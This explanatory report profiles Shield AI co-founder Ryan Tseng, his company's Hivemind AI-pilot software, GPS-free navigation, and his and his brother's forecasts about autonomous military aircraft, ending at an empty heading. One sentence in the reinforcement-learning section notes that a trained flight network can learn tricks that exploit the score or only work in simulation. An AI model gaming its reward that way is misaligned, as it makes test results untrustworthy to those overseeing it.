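# Ryan Tseng's predictions about AI-piloted aircraft and the future of air combat

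## Who is Ryan Tseng, and what is an AI pilot?

Ryan Tseng is an engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded Shield AI, an American company that makes software to fly military aircraft without a human pilot. He led it as chief executive from 2015 until May 2025 and has stayed on as a senior executive. He predicts that such software will spread to every military vehicle and weapon, and he argues that air forces should buy large numbers of cheaper aircraft for it to fly. His company sells the software and some of the aircraft, so he gains if governments believe him. Investors valued Shield AI at $28.8 billion in November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Shield AI buys radar maker Echodyne for $5.3B at a $28.8B valuation*). Until then, governments had been the only end users of its products.

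Shield AI calls its product, Hivemind, an "AI pilot," meaning software on board an aircraft that flies it and makes tactical decisions without a remote human operator. The company's engineers adapt Hivemind to many kinds of aircraft.

### From charging pads to aircraft

Tseng studied electrical engineering at the University of Florida and earned an MBA at MIT, according to *Ryan Tseng Chief Executive Officer, Co-Founder Shield AI*, a profile from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. He started his first company, WiPower, because he was annoyed as an undergraduate at having to carry a bundle of chargers everywhere. *WiPower* (Dunn, 2009), a promotional article in a university magazine, describes a pad whose coil creates a magnetic field, which drives a current in a second coil inside a phone or laptop. Electric toothbrushes already charged this way, but only when they sat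 in the right spot. Tseng's team threw out about half of its research before it had a pad that could charge several devices in any position. The Department of Defense had already given WiPower $70,000 to work on a cable-free power pack for soldiers.

After the chip maker Qualcomm bought WiPower, Tseng ran its wireless-charging group for about four years. He described what happened next in a talk at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, transcribed in *Shield AI’s Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD* (2025). His younger brother Brandon, a former Navy SEAL, asked him for help rehearsing for a Harvard Business School admissions interview. Some weeks later, Brandon proposed using self-driving car technology to protect soldiers and civilians. Ryan admired the mission but thought it was "a dumb business". He told Brandon to ask a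 hundred strangers how real the problem was, and Brandon agreed on condition that Ryan came too. Ryan was won over when he learned that troops clearing a building have to send somebody through the door first, with no idea what is behind it.

The brothers founded Shield AI in 2015 with Andrew Reiter, an engineer who worked on AI and autonomy. Investors first offered them $5 million on the condition that they give up military work. They refused, and took another year to raise $800,000. Their first customer was the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that links start-ups with the armed forces.

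Tseng calls the plan that followed "climbing the aviation food chain". The company would write one body of software, prove it on small quadcopters inside buildings, and then move it to larger and more important aircraft. It started small partly because, he joked, nobody would give three people in a garage the keys to a jet. The other reason was technical. Concrete walls block both satellite navigation and radio links, so a quadcopter in a stairwell faces much the same problem as a jet over a battlefield full of jammers. Brandon credited a Naval Academy classmate who flew F-18s with pointing out the similarity, in Booz Allen's *Autonomy at the Tactical Edge* (2025). Brandon says the quadcopter, Nova, went to Afghanistan in 2018. But the Pentagon spends little on quadcopters, Ryan told Mathews in *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield* (2025), and the company needed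 a bigger aircraft.

Shield AI expanded in 2021 by buying two companies. Heron Systems had written the software that beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight in 2020, and Martin UAV made the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that takes off and lands vertically. Shield AI (2021) announced on 22 July that it had acquired Heron, and six days later Shield AI (2021) announced an agreement to buy Martin UAV. Defense Daily reported at the time that the second deal would close within ten days and that Shield AI had only about 240 employees. Brandon, who considers the two purchases the company's boldest bet, correctly dates them to 2021. Ryan Tseng dated both to 2020 in his CSIS talk, and Cushman repeated that date in *Shield AI pushes autonomy industry forward*.

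The company had more than 900 employees by March 2025 and close to 2,300 by November 2026. Its revenue in 2025 was about $300 million. Mathews reported that Hivemind, the software at the centre of Tseng's forecasts, brought in about 30% of revenue in the year to March 2025.

Tseng stepped down as chief executive during this growth. Shield AI (2025) announced in March that Gary Steele, who had run the software companies Proofpoint and Splunk, would take over on 13 May. Tseng told Mathews that once the company reached 1,000 people, he doubted he was the right person to take it to 5,000. An accident may also have contributed. In 2024 a V-BAT tipped over during a Navy test and its propeller cut off the tips of a serviceman's fingers. The investigation delayed contracts, and Shield AI blamed it for missing its revenue target by $100 million. Tseng denied that this had any connection with his decision,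 and Peter Levine, an investor on the board, insisted that nobody had pushed him out, though both men have an interest in how his departure is seen.

A remark by "Shield AI's president, Tseng" could come from either Ryan or his brother Brandon, and they do not make the same predictions. Brandon had already used that title while Ryan was chief executive. The March announcement made Ryan president, but Brandon was still using the title in the Booz Allen interview in the autumn of 2025. That December, Mathews called Ryan chief strategy officer and Brandon president. Around June 2026, Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* called Ryan president again.

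### What an AI pilot does that an autopilot does not

An ordinary autopilot holds a course and altitude, or follows a list of points entered beforehand. If a new radar appears beside the route, the aircraft flies past it anyway. With a remotely piloted drone such as the American Predator or Reaper, a pilot on the ground controls the aircraft over a radio or satellite link and can respond to the radar as long as the link holds. If an enemy jams the link, the drone can at best follow a stored routine, such as circling or flying home.

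Drone shows are less advanced than they look. Thousands of drones can form a dragon over a city because each one follows its own preprogrammed track and uses GPS to stay on it. No drone has to respond to any other. Tseng said of these displays that "you either have GPS or you don't", and that having it makes them dramatically easier. Gregory Allen, who was interviewing him, described the harder military version, in which a hundred drones cannot communicate with one another and still have to work as a team by watching each other and their surroundings.

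An AI pilot is given a goal and works out the route and manoeuvres itself, changing them as conditions change. According to an ASDNews article (2026) that reads like a company release, Hivemind goes beyond an autopilot because it can reroute around no-fly zones, avoid obstacles and respond to unexpected conditions.

Brandon Tseng explained Hivemind's design in The War Zone's *The Revolution Of AI-Enabled Autonomous Piloting With Shield AI’s Brandon Tseng*, an interview given while Ryan was still chief executive. Hivemind has three parts. Perception turns sensor readings into an estimate of the aircraft's position, a map, and a list of what is nearby, such as a window or a missile launcher. Cognition stores the mission, such as searching a building or fighting another jet, and chooses the next move. Action turns that move into commands. Hivemind usually sends instructions to the autopilot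 and the aircraft's other systems, much as a human pilot would, rather than replacing the autopilot. All the computing happens on board because an enemy could jam a link to a distant server.

People are still involved, but they do less flying. Brandon described an engineer who was briefing about 20 government customers when one of them realised that the engineer was also in charge of the V-BATs flying at the time.

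Moving Hivemind to a new aircraft means adapting it to different sensors and controls, which Brandon said was somewhere between installing a phone app and complex surgery in difficulty. He said that about 90% of the work carries over, and that a Firejet target drone was ready to fly after 120 days, compared with three years for the F-16. Brandon was selling the software, and his comparison makes it look somewhat easier to adapt than it is. The F-16 carried people, whereas a target drone is built to be shot at, and that difference alone would account for some of the extra time.

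### Finding a position without GPS

Everything else an AI pilot does depends on a decent estimate of where the aircraft is. GPS normally supplies one, but its satellite signals are so weak on arrival that a modest transmitter can drown them out over a large area. Militaries call such places GPS-denied. Tseng said in 2025 that much of the effort in military autonomy was going into getting back what GPS used to provide. He described the method as gathering whatever observations are available and combining them into an estimate.

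The aircraft begins with a known position, and an inertial measurement unit tracks its movement from there, using accelerometers to measure changes in speed and gyroscopes to measure rotation. The computer adds up the accelerations to get velocity, then adds up the velocities to get distance travelled. Jammers can't interfere because the system uses no outside signals, but small errors accumulate. A constant error *b* in measured acceleration produces a position error of about ½*bt*² after time *t*. If *b* is a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the estimate is off by about 18 metres after one minute and by nearly 1.8 kilometres after ten. Problems at the start of a flight can also cause large errors. One V-BAT in Ukraine flew about 60 kilometres the wrong way after it lost GPS at two feet above the ground instead of the 200 its designers had planned for.

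So the computer needs outside measurements to correct its estimate. A camera pointing down can match roads and rivers against a stored map. A radio receiver can measure the direction or distance of transmitters at known locations. A star camera measures the angles of known stars, which give a position when combined with the exact time and an accurate measurement of which way is down. An error of one sixtieth of a degree in that measurement shifts the position by about 1.85 kilometres, so on a small aircraft the stars may be more useful for correcting the heading. Tseng also mentioned thermal cameras, which can see the ground at night, and magnetometers, which measure the Earth's magnetic field.

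The computer then has to merge readings that disagree, usually with a Kalman filter, which weights each source by its reliability. Suppose the inertial estimate has a typical error of 100 metres, a camera fix has a typical error of 20 metres, and the two positions are 130 metres apart. Each source is weighted in proportion to one over its error squared, so the camera gets about 96% of the total weight. The filter moves the estimate 125 metres towards the camera's position, and the typical error falls to just under 20 metres. Inertial tracking continues from the corrected point until the next fix. A well-designed filter also rejects a fix that is very inconsistent with the rest, since the camera may have matched the wrong river.

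Tseng said the aircraft carries many sensors, even with a good camera, because it can meet roughly eight main sets of conditions, and a downward-facing camera copes with just one. He said cloud, darkness and open sea each defeat the camera. He probably arrived at eight by treating each of the three as either present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The camera works only over land, by day, under a clear sky. This rule of thumb doesn't account for how often each condition occurs, but it shows why a successful test on a sunny day over farmland is weak evidence about a flight across the Pacific at night.

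### Learning to manoeuvre

Besides knowing the aircraft's position, the software needs to know how to out-turn another fighter. Heron's speciality was reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. A neural network flies a simulated jet. Many times a second, the simulator gives it the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, and the network responds with settings for the stick and throttle. The simulator works out what happens next and awards points, perhaps a few for keeping the nose on the opponent within gun range and a large penalty for hitting the ground. Training adjusts the network to raise its expected total score, E[Σ γ*ᵗrₜ*], where *rₜ* is the score at step *t* and γ, a number just below 1, makes later points count slightly less. At first the jet flies badly and crashes, but over a very large number of fights, the moves that led to high totals become more likely.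 In the multi-agent form that Heron used, several networks train together, so the opposition can improve as the learner does. This method is attractive because nobody has to write down the rules of dogfighting. But the network learns whatever the score rewards, which can include tricks that work only in the simulator or are too dangerous to try near another aircraft, so flights in real jets are important evidence. In 2021 Shield AI described Hivemind as combining reinforcement learning with path planning, mapping and computer vision.

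### Flying is separate from firing

Flying and shooting can be automated separately. An aircraft can take off, navigate, search and land under software control while a person makes every decision to shoot, and some ships carry defensive guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. American policy also separates the two. It classifies autonomous weapons mainly by the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. Armed systems must be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation and does not require a person to approve each shot.

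Brandon Tseng has taken a firmer position. In an article Shield AI (2024) posted that October, he said of the use of lethal force, "That is a human decision and it will always be a human decision."

The division is less clear in practice, because a V-BAT carries no weapon but can find a missile launcher and pass on its coordinates for someone else's rocket. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring the V-BAT's software under the definition. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that.

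## What has he predicted about AI pilots, and by when?

Ryan Tseng made his biggest forecast at CSIS in June 2025, when he described the end state for military AI as "mass deployment of hyper intelligent AI on every vehicle or weapon in the arsenal". He didn't say when that would come. The year 2035, which comes up in several interviews about Shield AI, is his brother Brandon's forecast, and Brandon has since pushed it back. The only firm deadline Ryan has given is for a much smaller prediction, that teams of V-BATs would be on the battlefield in 2024.

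### What Ryan has said, year by year

When Shield AI bought Heron Systems in July 2021, Ryan said that putting Heron's AI pilot into service "must be a national security priority" because China was already showing comparable results. A month later, Shield AI (2021) announced a $210 million funding round that valued it at over $1 billion. This time he talked about the company's future rather than air combat, saying he wanted it to become a "21st century defense prime" with software as its main advantage. Defense primes are the big contractors that governments hire to deliver whole weapon systems.

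His first general forecast came with another funding round, which Shield AI (2022) announced on 9 June. "The future of defense aviation is autonomy," he said, and he called AI pilots "the most disruptive defense technology of our generation". The release also quotes Brandon as arguing that Russia and China were jamming GPS and communications, so the United States and its allies needed AI-piloted swarms, which would be harder to wipe out than an aircraft carrier. Airforce Technology attributed Brandon's quote to Ryan.

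On 30 August 2023, Shield AI (2023) announced that three V-BATs had worked as a team to monitor simulated wildfires in a demonstration for AFWERX, the US Air Force's innovation arm. Ryan said in the announcement that this teaming "will be a fielded capability next year". On 9 October, Shield AI (2023) launched it as V-BAT Teams, a product consisting of a computer running Hivemind that slots into the aircraft's payload bay. Ryan said that the teams "can be purchased today and will be on the battlefield in 2024". The company was taking orders for delivery in 2024, so his forecast was also a sales promise.

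On 29 December, when Shield AI expanded a funding round to $500 million, Ryan Tseng said AI pilots "are becoming a strategic conventional deterrent" in the same class as aircraft carriers and guided missile submarines (Shield AI, 2023). A conventional deterrent is a non-nuclear force strong enough to discourage an attack. Tseng didn't say when AI pilots would fully become one.

In April 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in Shield AI, published *The Future of Drone Warfare* (Tseng, Bry and Cronin, 2025), a recording of a panel at its American Dynamism Summit. Tseng, Bry and Cronin discussed swarms, Chinese drone production and the role of autonomy in war. The published description also lists a segment on future scenarios but includes no dated forecast.

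At CSIS in June, Ryan expected good substitutes for GPS "pretty quickly", followed by very large teams of vehicles and weapons working together. When Gregory Allen then asked where Shield AI would be in 2030, Ryan said he hoped it would be "making mission impact at tremendous scale", but gave no numbers.

On the same day, Shield AI (2025) published a tenth-anniversary letter signed by both brothers. They wrote, "The next decade will define how autonomy shapes national security." This is the closest Ryan comes to predicting that AI pilots will be pervasive within the decade, but it is a much weaker claim, because autonomy could shape national security a great deal by 2035 even if most military aircraft still had human pilots.

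His most recent large claim is about the X-BAT, an uncrewed jet that Shield AI is developing to take off and land vertically. According to Aerospace America's *Defense Startup Debuted World’s First AI-Piloted Fighter Jet Requiring No Runway*, he told an aerospace conference in January 2026 that it "is going to transform military aviation forever", though he again gave no year. He thinks combat aircraft that need no runway matter as much as stealth did, because enemy missiles can now reach every airfield.

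### Brandon's 2035 forecast

In 2015 Brandon asked himself what the military of 2035 might look like. He told The War Zone that by 2035 AI should power, command and manoeuvre every military asset, and he repeated this to S&P Global Market Intelligence in May 2024. Worded this way, the prediction was partly a recommendation. He thought it would be a shame to leave people in charge of piloting, since AI would do it better and faster and a force without it would lose.

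Brandon Tseng (2026) described this more plainly as a prediction while giving a later date for it in *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft*, an interview published on 24 August. He recalled believing in 2015 that autonomous systems would be ubiquitous in defence by 2035, with swarms of robots on the battlefield and AI piloting every military asset. He now expects this by 2040–2045. He had already suggested the later dates in Masters of Scale's *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*, an interview earlier in 2026, where he called the momentum "unstoppable".

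In 2015, Tseng thought AI pilots would be ubiquitous in 20 years. In 2026, he thinks that is still 14 to 19 years away, so his estimate of the remaining time has fallen by only one to six years in eleven years.

Brandon blames slow procurement and reluctant investors. All 30 of the investors the founders met in August 2015 turned them down, and only two of the next 25 said yes. But a lack of funding can't explain much of the delay, because Shield AI was worth over $1 billion by 2021. Slow procurement is a more plausible explanation. Brandon doesn't mention technical difficulty, although Ryan had told CSIS a year earlier that much of the work on autonomy was going into replacing GPS.

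Some of Brandon's other forecasts are easier to check. He said in October 2023 that V-BAT teams would start with four aircraft and double in size every year "for the foreseeable future". That would mean teams of 32 aircraft by October 2026 and more than a thousand by 2031. He also expects every modern military to "proclaim" a million-drone force within about five years, though a government could do so before it has the drones. In October 2023, when Shield AI (2023) announced $200 million in new funding, he called affordable mass the most important non-nuclear deterrent for the next 30 years. By 2026 he was saying much the same about AI and autonomy for the next 100 years.

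He told Masters of Scale that older aircraft would remain, but in far smaller numbers, like desktop computers now that people have phones.

### What Ryan thinks is in the way

Ryan complained at CSIS that changing the flight software in some American programmes "can take the better part of a year". He wants to change, test and deploy software within 24 hours in total. His model is the response to a V-BAT that flew 60 kilometres the wrong way in Ukraine. The team fixed the software within 24 hours and replanned the operation in another 24, and the mission then succeeded.

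He attributes the American delays to how much danger officials will accept, a setting he calls the "risk rheostat". He agrees that crashing a plane is serious and that a country under attack has good reason to take more risks. But he knows of no company that really practises getting an update into combat within 24 or 48 hours, and he doubts that anyone could suddenly learn to do it during a war.

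That seems right about practice. The story from Ukraine is weaker evidence about safety, because one successful quick fix doesn't show how often quick fixes go wrong. A V-BAT also injured a serviceman in a 2024 accident, so these aircraft can hurt people even with nobody on board.

The speed has to come with what Ryan calls performance and assurance. Performance means the aircraft does its mission well, and assurance means it is airworthy and secure against hacking. Speed is hard to combine with these because any change to the software, even an improvement, can make earlier tests less relevant. Suppose an air force wants to be 95% confident that a new version fails dangerously on fewer than one flight in a thousand. Testers would need about 3,000 flights in a row without a dangerous failure, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. No one can fly that many in a day, so a 24-hour cycle has to rely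 on simulation, or on showing that the change was so limited that most of the old test results still apply.

Shield AI has since invested in simulation. Fortune (2026) reported in March that it was buying Aechelon, which makes tactical simulations. TBPN Digest (2026), summarising an interview with Tseng that month, gives two reasons: American training ranges are tiny compared with the Pacific, so forces can't rehearse the scenarios that matter most, and different suppliers' simulators couldn't connect to one another. This is a good argument for a shared simulator, but only real flights can show whether an aircraft that passes in the simulator will also behave well in the air.

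Another obstacle is the shortage of development tools. Ryan compared autonomy with mobile apps, where Apple and Google provide standard tools and guardrails that let people with ordinary skills build something that works. But a new autonomy project often starts from scratch with a group of AI and robotics PhDs, and there aren't enough of them to do this for every vehicle and weapon.

Shield AI also sells a remedy for this problem, a set of tools for other companies and governments called Hivemind Enterprise. When Shield AI (2025) raised $240 million in March, it planned to use the money to expand the product. Brandon told Masters of Scale that two engineers can now build an AI pilot for a one-way attack drone, which destroys itself on its target, in under two weeks. He said the same work would have taken 150 engineers 18 months four years earlier. Taken literally, his figures mean the work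 has fallen from 2,700 engineer-months to about one.

If that's accurate, the shortage of experts is no longer much of an obstacle for simple drones. But the two engineers are building on years of other people's work, since most of Hivemind carries over from earlier aircraft. A fighter is also much harder than a one-way attack drone, which never has to land, because a fighter has to fly near people and return.

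After ten years in the business, Tseng still finds it "shocking" how many people have a say in a Pentagon purchase. He would like officials to describe a problem and let companies propose solutions, because recognising a problem is usually quicker than specifying the answer. This would probably save time, and it would also benefit a company that already has a product to offer.

Ryan isn't entirely consistent about which obstacle matters most. He called the positioning problem "really the only thing" slowing large teams of machines, and a few sentences later he named the lack of an industrial process as a major gap. The industrial process seems more important for his forecast about the whole arsenal, because a navigation system that works on one aircraft still has to be installed on thousands of others.

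### Will there still be human pilots?

Brigadier General Doug Wickert was much more cautious in December 2024. He commanded the test wing at Edwards Air Force Base, which flies a modified F-16 under AI control. At the time, Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy were advising President-elect Trump and mocking the military for buying crewed fighters. In Defense One's *Robot reality check*, Wickert said that people might someday rely completely on robotic warfare, but that "it is centuries away". He said AI pilots were already remarkable but still made "unexpected" choices in flight tests.

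In the two years since his remarks about the software, the Air Force has made a much larger commitment to crewed aircraft. In March 2025 it announced that its next fighter, the F-47, would have a pilot on board, and an aircraft like that stays in service for decades.

Moscioni (2025), in *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*, makes the fuller case. Moscioni is a US Navy pilot who wrote the paper as a researcher at Harvard, so it isn't an official view. He recalls that around 2010, people told students who hoped to fly fighters that they would be the last generation to do so. In 2015 the Navy secretary, Ray Mabus, said the F-35 "almost certainly will be" the last crewed fighter the Navy would buy. The F-47, another crewed fighter, came later.

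Moscioni expects uncrewed jets to support crewed fighters in combat, as planned under Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), the Air Force programme to buy such uncrewed jets. A person may choose the strategy, targets and weapons, while software handles the detailed manoeuvring. He wants the United States to keep crewed aircraft until the end of the century.

The failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust anyone who predicts the end of human fighter pilots. They are weaker evidence against AI pilots, because much of the excitement around 2010 was about remotely piloted drones like the Reaper, which needed a radio link that AI pilots are meant to work without.

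Ryan predicts AI on every vehicle and weapon, but he hasn't predicted that human fighter pilots will disappear. An F-47 could carry both a person and an AI pilot, as the modified F-16 at Edwards already does. Wickert was rejecting the idea of relying completely on machines, which goes much further than Ryan's prediction. The sceptics disagree more directly with Brandon, who wants AI to do the piloting and commanding everywhere.

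Ryan still has a reason to expect slow progress. Wickert said uncrewed jets would get different levels of autonomy, step by step, as the Air Force came to trust the software. If each step takes years of testing, AI will reach the whole arsenal slowly even if nobody objects to it in principle.

### What he gains from the forecasts

Ryan usually makes these predictions when Shield AI is raising money or promoting a product. The June 2022 and December 2023 predictions came with funding rounds, and the August and October 2023 predictions promoted V-BAT Teams. The January 2026 speech promoted the X-BAT, which Fortune (2025) described as part of a plan to raise revenue by 70% to 100% a year until it reaches $1 billion. The company told Fortune in March 2026 that it expected revenue to grow by more than 80% that year, to at least $540 million. It can't keep growing at this rate unless governments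 buy far more autonomous technology than they do now.

The obstacles he names may be real, but naming them also serves Shield AI, which sells development tools and simulation and would benefit from faster approvals. He admitted at CSIS that "very little" of what militaries had deployed could do entirely without GPS. That admission is more credible than his grand forecasts because it makes the future he predicts look further off. It also makes the V-BAT look good, though, since he had just described it flying without GPS in Ukraine.

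Brandon's revision is more believable than his original date for a similar reason. A company raising money has little to gain from telling investors that its market will mature five or ten years late. But blaming the Pentagon for the delay is also a way to press it to buy faster.

### Which claims could turn out to be wrong?

The forecast about V-BAT Teams is the easiest to test. It was wrong if no military used several V-BATs working together under Hivemind on a battlefield before the end of 2024. Rozouvan reported in *Shield AI's V-BAT UAS operational in Ukraine since August 2024* that V-BATs were tracking Russian air defences in summer 2024, but this doesn't show that they flew as a team. The August 2023 version said teaming would be "a fielded capability", which is easier to satisfy because a unit can receive equipment without taking it into combat.

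"Pretty quickly" is vaguer, but if most new military drones still depend on GPS in 2030, five years after Ryan said it, he will have been wrong by any ordinary meaning of the phrase.

Tseng set no deadline for his forecast of AI on every vehicle and weapon, so no date will prove it wrong. The forecast would be literally false if governments permanently kept such software off even one kind of weapon, perhaps nuclear missiles, though he could reasonably reply that he was describing a trend. "Hyper intelligent" is also undefined, so people could disagree about whether a fairly simple AI pilot counts.

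Ryan's comparison of AI pilots to carriers and submarines is even harder to test, because an enemy that doesn't attack may have been deterred or may never have planned to. Brandon "promised" on Masters of Scale that Russia would not have invaded Ukraine if hundreds of thousands of drones had been waiting at the border, but that can't be tested. A more practical test is whether governments in a crisis start sending AI-piloted aircraft where they would once have sent a carrier, which would make Ryan's comparison look much stronger.

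## Why does he want large numbers of cheaper autonomous aircraft?

Ryan Tseng thinks air forces own too few aircraft and that each one costs too much to lose. At CSIS he gave the example of the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, who were shooting down very expensive aircraft with "very low-cost Iranian surface-to-air missiles". Gregory Allen said the United States had been losing Reapers there much faster than usual. Brandon Tseng says the United States has lost roughly 50 Predators since 2023, many to cheap mobile weapons. He probably means Reapers, since the Air Force retired the original Predator in 2018. Allen put the price of a Reaper at $25 million, so 50 would cost $1.25 billion.

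If an air force switched to cheaper remotely piloted drones, a jammer that cuts their radio links could stop a hundred of them as easily as one. Shield AI's first V-BATs in Ukraine failed early in the war because they weren't ready for jamming.

Remote control also takes a lot of people. When Shield AI launched V-BAT Teams on 9 October 2023, Ryan said that swarms didn't exist because "our pilots are too few and the rules-based autonomy solutions are too dumb". Built In's *Shield AI’s New AI Product for Unmanned Aircraft Flight*, a company-sponsored article published the next month, gives the usual ratio as one or two pilots per aircraft, even for drones. At that ratio, a hundred drones in the air would need 100 to 200 pilots, and more to relieve them. V-BAT Teams was supposed to let one pilot control a group of drones. Pilots who fly on board are also expensive to train. In Shephard's *Fifth-gen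 capability without the cost*, Armor Harris, who runs Shield AI's aircraft division, put the cost at $10 million each.

Ryan uses "rules-based autonomy" to mean software that follows instructions programmers wrote in advance, such as turning away when a radar appears. These instructions are harder to write when several conditions apply at once, such as a radar ahead, a no-fly zone to the left and a teammate running out of fuel. Ten yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, and four aircraft with ten conditions each can be in about a trillion combined states. Programmers can cover many of these states with a few general rules, which makes the problem somewhat easier.

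Tseng concludes that air forces need affordable mass, meaning many aircraft that can fly themselves and are cheap enough to lose. The missiles are a reason to buy cheaper aircraft, while jamming and the pilot shortage are reasons to make them autonomous. But he still has to show that aircraft this cheap can be useful.

### How many V-BATs does a Reaper buy?

Ryan told CSIS that a V-BAT costs about $1 million and can fly for about 12 hours. Allen thought a Reaper cost about $25 million and could fly for 24 to 36 hours. For the price of one Reaper, an air force could buy 25 V-BATs, which could fly a combined 300 hours if each flew once. That is 8 to 12 times as long as one Reaper flight.

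The V-BATs could also crash or get shot down more often than Reapers without costing more. Suppose Reapers fly for 30 hours at a time and the enemy destroys one every 100 flights. The losses would cost $25 million per 3,000 hours, or about $8,300 an hour. V-BAT losses would cost the same per hour if the enemy destroyed one every ten flights. Across Allen's full range of flight times, V-BATs could be lost 8 to 12 times as often per flight as Reapers for the same hourly cost.

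These are rough prices from a conversation, and neither man said what they included. The aircraft also do different jobs. A Reaper can carry missiles and heavier sensors, while a V-BAT is unarmed.

Distance matters too, because flying to and from the target leaves less time over it. If the target is five hours away, a V-BAT has only two hours there before it must turn back. The 25 V-BATs would get 50 hours over the target between them, compared with 20 for a Reaper that can fly for 30 hours. That reduces their advantage from ten times to two and a half, assuming both aircraft fly at the same speed. A Reaper is faster, so the advantage would be smaller still.

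V-BATs depend less on bases than Reapers do. One of the Tseng brothers told Breaking Defense that a few people can launch a V-BAT from a patch of ground 12 feet square, whereas a Reaper needs a runway. But someone has to launch, recover and refuel all 25 V-BATs. The same brother said that logistics, not Hivemind, limited how big a swarm could get.

Even at $1 million, a V-BAT lost to a $200,000 missile is a bad trade unless the aircraft has already found something valuable. Ryan's favourite example of such a find is a Russian air defence system in Ukraine, which he valued at $100 million.

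### Why numbers aren't enough

At CSIS, Allen said Ukraine was aiming to build well over 1.5 million drones a year. Ryan called such numbers staggering, but asked how anyone could send out that many drones "and not get effect". He said the front line hardly moved and neither side was winning. Allen objected that Russia had suffered over a million dead and wounded and that Ukraine had not fallen. Ryan conceded this was "absolutely fair".

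Allen was right to object, because a front line that doesn't move is partly a success for Ukraine, which is defending itself. But his casualty figure covers every kind of weapon, so it doesn't show how much the drones contributed.

Ryan then made a narrower and better argument, that drones "have to be well placed". He said Ukraine had trouble finding out where to send its drones and what they had done there, because it was hard to see far behind Russian lines. If an army sends *N* drones, a fraction *f* of them go to real targets, and a fraction *h* of those hit, it can expect *N* × *f* × *h* hits. Raising *f* from 10% to 20% would double the expected hits, just as doubling drone production would.

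Brandon often makes the same argument. He said that in the 1991 Gulf War the United States had air superiority and precision weapons but still struggled to find Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. He estimates that American forces now watch less than 10% of the significant terrain in a war zone over a typical day. Shield AI sells the V-BAT to fill this gap, so the brothers have a commercial reason to emphasise it, but the Scud hunt happened long before the company existed. The argument also implies that some of the money for attack drones might be better spent on aircraft that search.

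### X-BAT is a much more expensive kind of mass

Shield AI says X-BAT will cost about $27 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Navy Invests in Shield's Vertical-Takeoff Drone; Air Force Holds Off*. That is slightly more than the price Allen gives for a Reaper and far more than the price of the simplest military drones. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (2025) describes a plan to buy one-way attack drones at $5,000 each, falling to $2,300. At $5,000 each, 5,400 of these drones would cost as much as one X-BAT.

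X-BAT looks cheap only when compared with a crewed fighter. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Develops X-BAT Vertical Takeoff Drone* gives the average price of an F-35A as $100 million in 2025, enough to buy three or four X-BATs. According to Reuters, an F-35 costs $80 million or more, and the Air Force expects its CCAs to cost a third of that or less. A third of $80 million is about $27 million, so X-BAT's planned price is near the top of that range.

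Much of the difference from a small drone comes from the way X-BAT takes off. It stands on its tail and rises straight up, so its engine must produce more thrust than the aircraft weighs. Ryan gave its weight as 23,000 pounds in his January 2026 talk, reported by Aerospace America. Its engine, the F110 used in the F-16, produces around 29,000 pounds of thrust, about 1.26 times that weight. Brandon says most CCAs have engines that produce roughly 3,000 pounds, which is enough because they take off from runways and their wings provide lift. Seven such engines could not lift an X-BAT straight up.

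At very low speeds, too little air flows over the wings for steering, so X-BAT steers by swivelling its exhaust nozzle. GE Aerospace tested the nozzle three decades ago to make the F-16 more agile, then put it in storage, according to Defense One's *Back to life*. To land, X-BAT pitches up to vertical and descends tail first towards a trailer. In TWZ's *The Rise Of X-BAT*, Harris said the aircraft would have burned enough fuel by then to land without its afterburner, which matters for "not melting things on the ground".

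Shield AI promises long range and a large payload in return for the large engine. GE Aerospace (2026) says X-BAT can reach targets 1,000 nautical miles away and return, carry a weapon as large as the 2,000-pound class in each of its two internal bays, and generate 80 kilowatts of electrical power. Brandon says it carries about three times as much as most CCAs. Harris said it isn't meant for the tightest turns of a dogfight. The design is still changing. TWZ's *Could The X-BAT Stealth Fighter Drone Change The Air Combat Game?* (2026) reported that Shield AI showed a revised shape in April 2026.

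On 15 June 2026, Ryan said that X-BAT is not a CCA. "We don't need a mothership," he said in Aviation Week's *Shield AI Distances X-Bat From CCA Market Segment*. Unlike the first CCAs, X-BAT should be able to fly its whole mission without a crewed fighter.

The distinction is reasonable, but Shield AI hasn't always made it. Breaking Defense's *Shield AI unveils X-BAT, a VTOL stealth loyal wingman drone* (2025) described the aircraft as a companion for crewed jets. In his TWZ interview that month, Harris compared it with "other CCAs", and Defense One still called it a CCA in September 2026. The company also has a commercial reason to distinguish X-BAT from CCAs. Two days after Ryan's interview, Shield AI (2026) announced a contract to supply Hivemind for the Air Force's CCAs, so it would rather sell X-BAT as an addition to those jets than as a rival. Aviation Week's *Shield AI Pitches X-Bat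 To Replace U.S. Army Gray Eagle Fleet* reported that in October the company also planned to offer X-BAT to the Army as a replacement for the Gray Eagle, a propeller-driven drone.

Ryan also said that a human would give X-BAT the final command to fire. But X-BAT is supposed to keep fighting when the enemy jams its communications, and if it had to wait for a new command each time, jamming could stop it from shooting at all. Harris told TWZ that a jammed X-BAT would carry on under its last instructions and rules of engagement. He also described authorising it in advance to attack a particular kind of target once two different types of sensing had confirmed what the target was. The human's final command could then come hours before the shot.

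### Doing without runways

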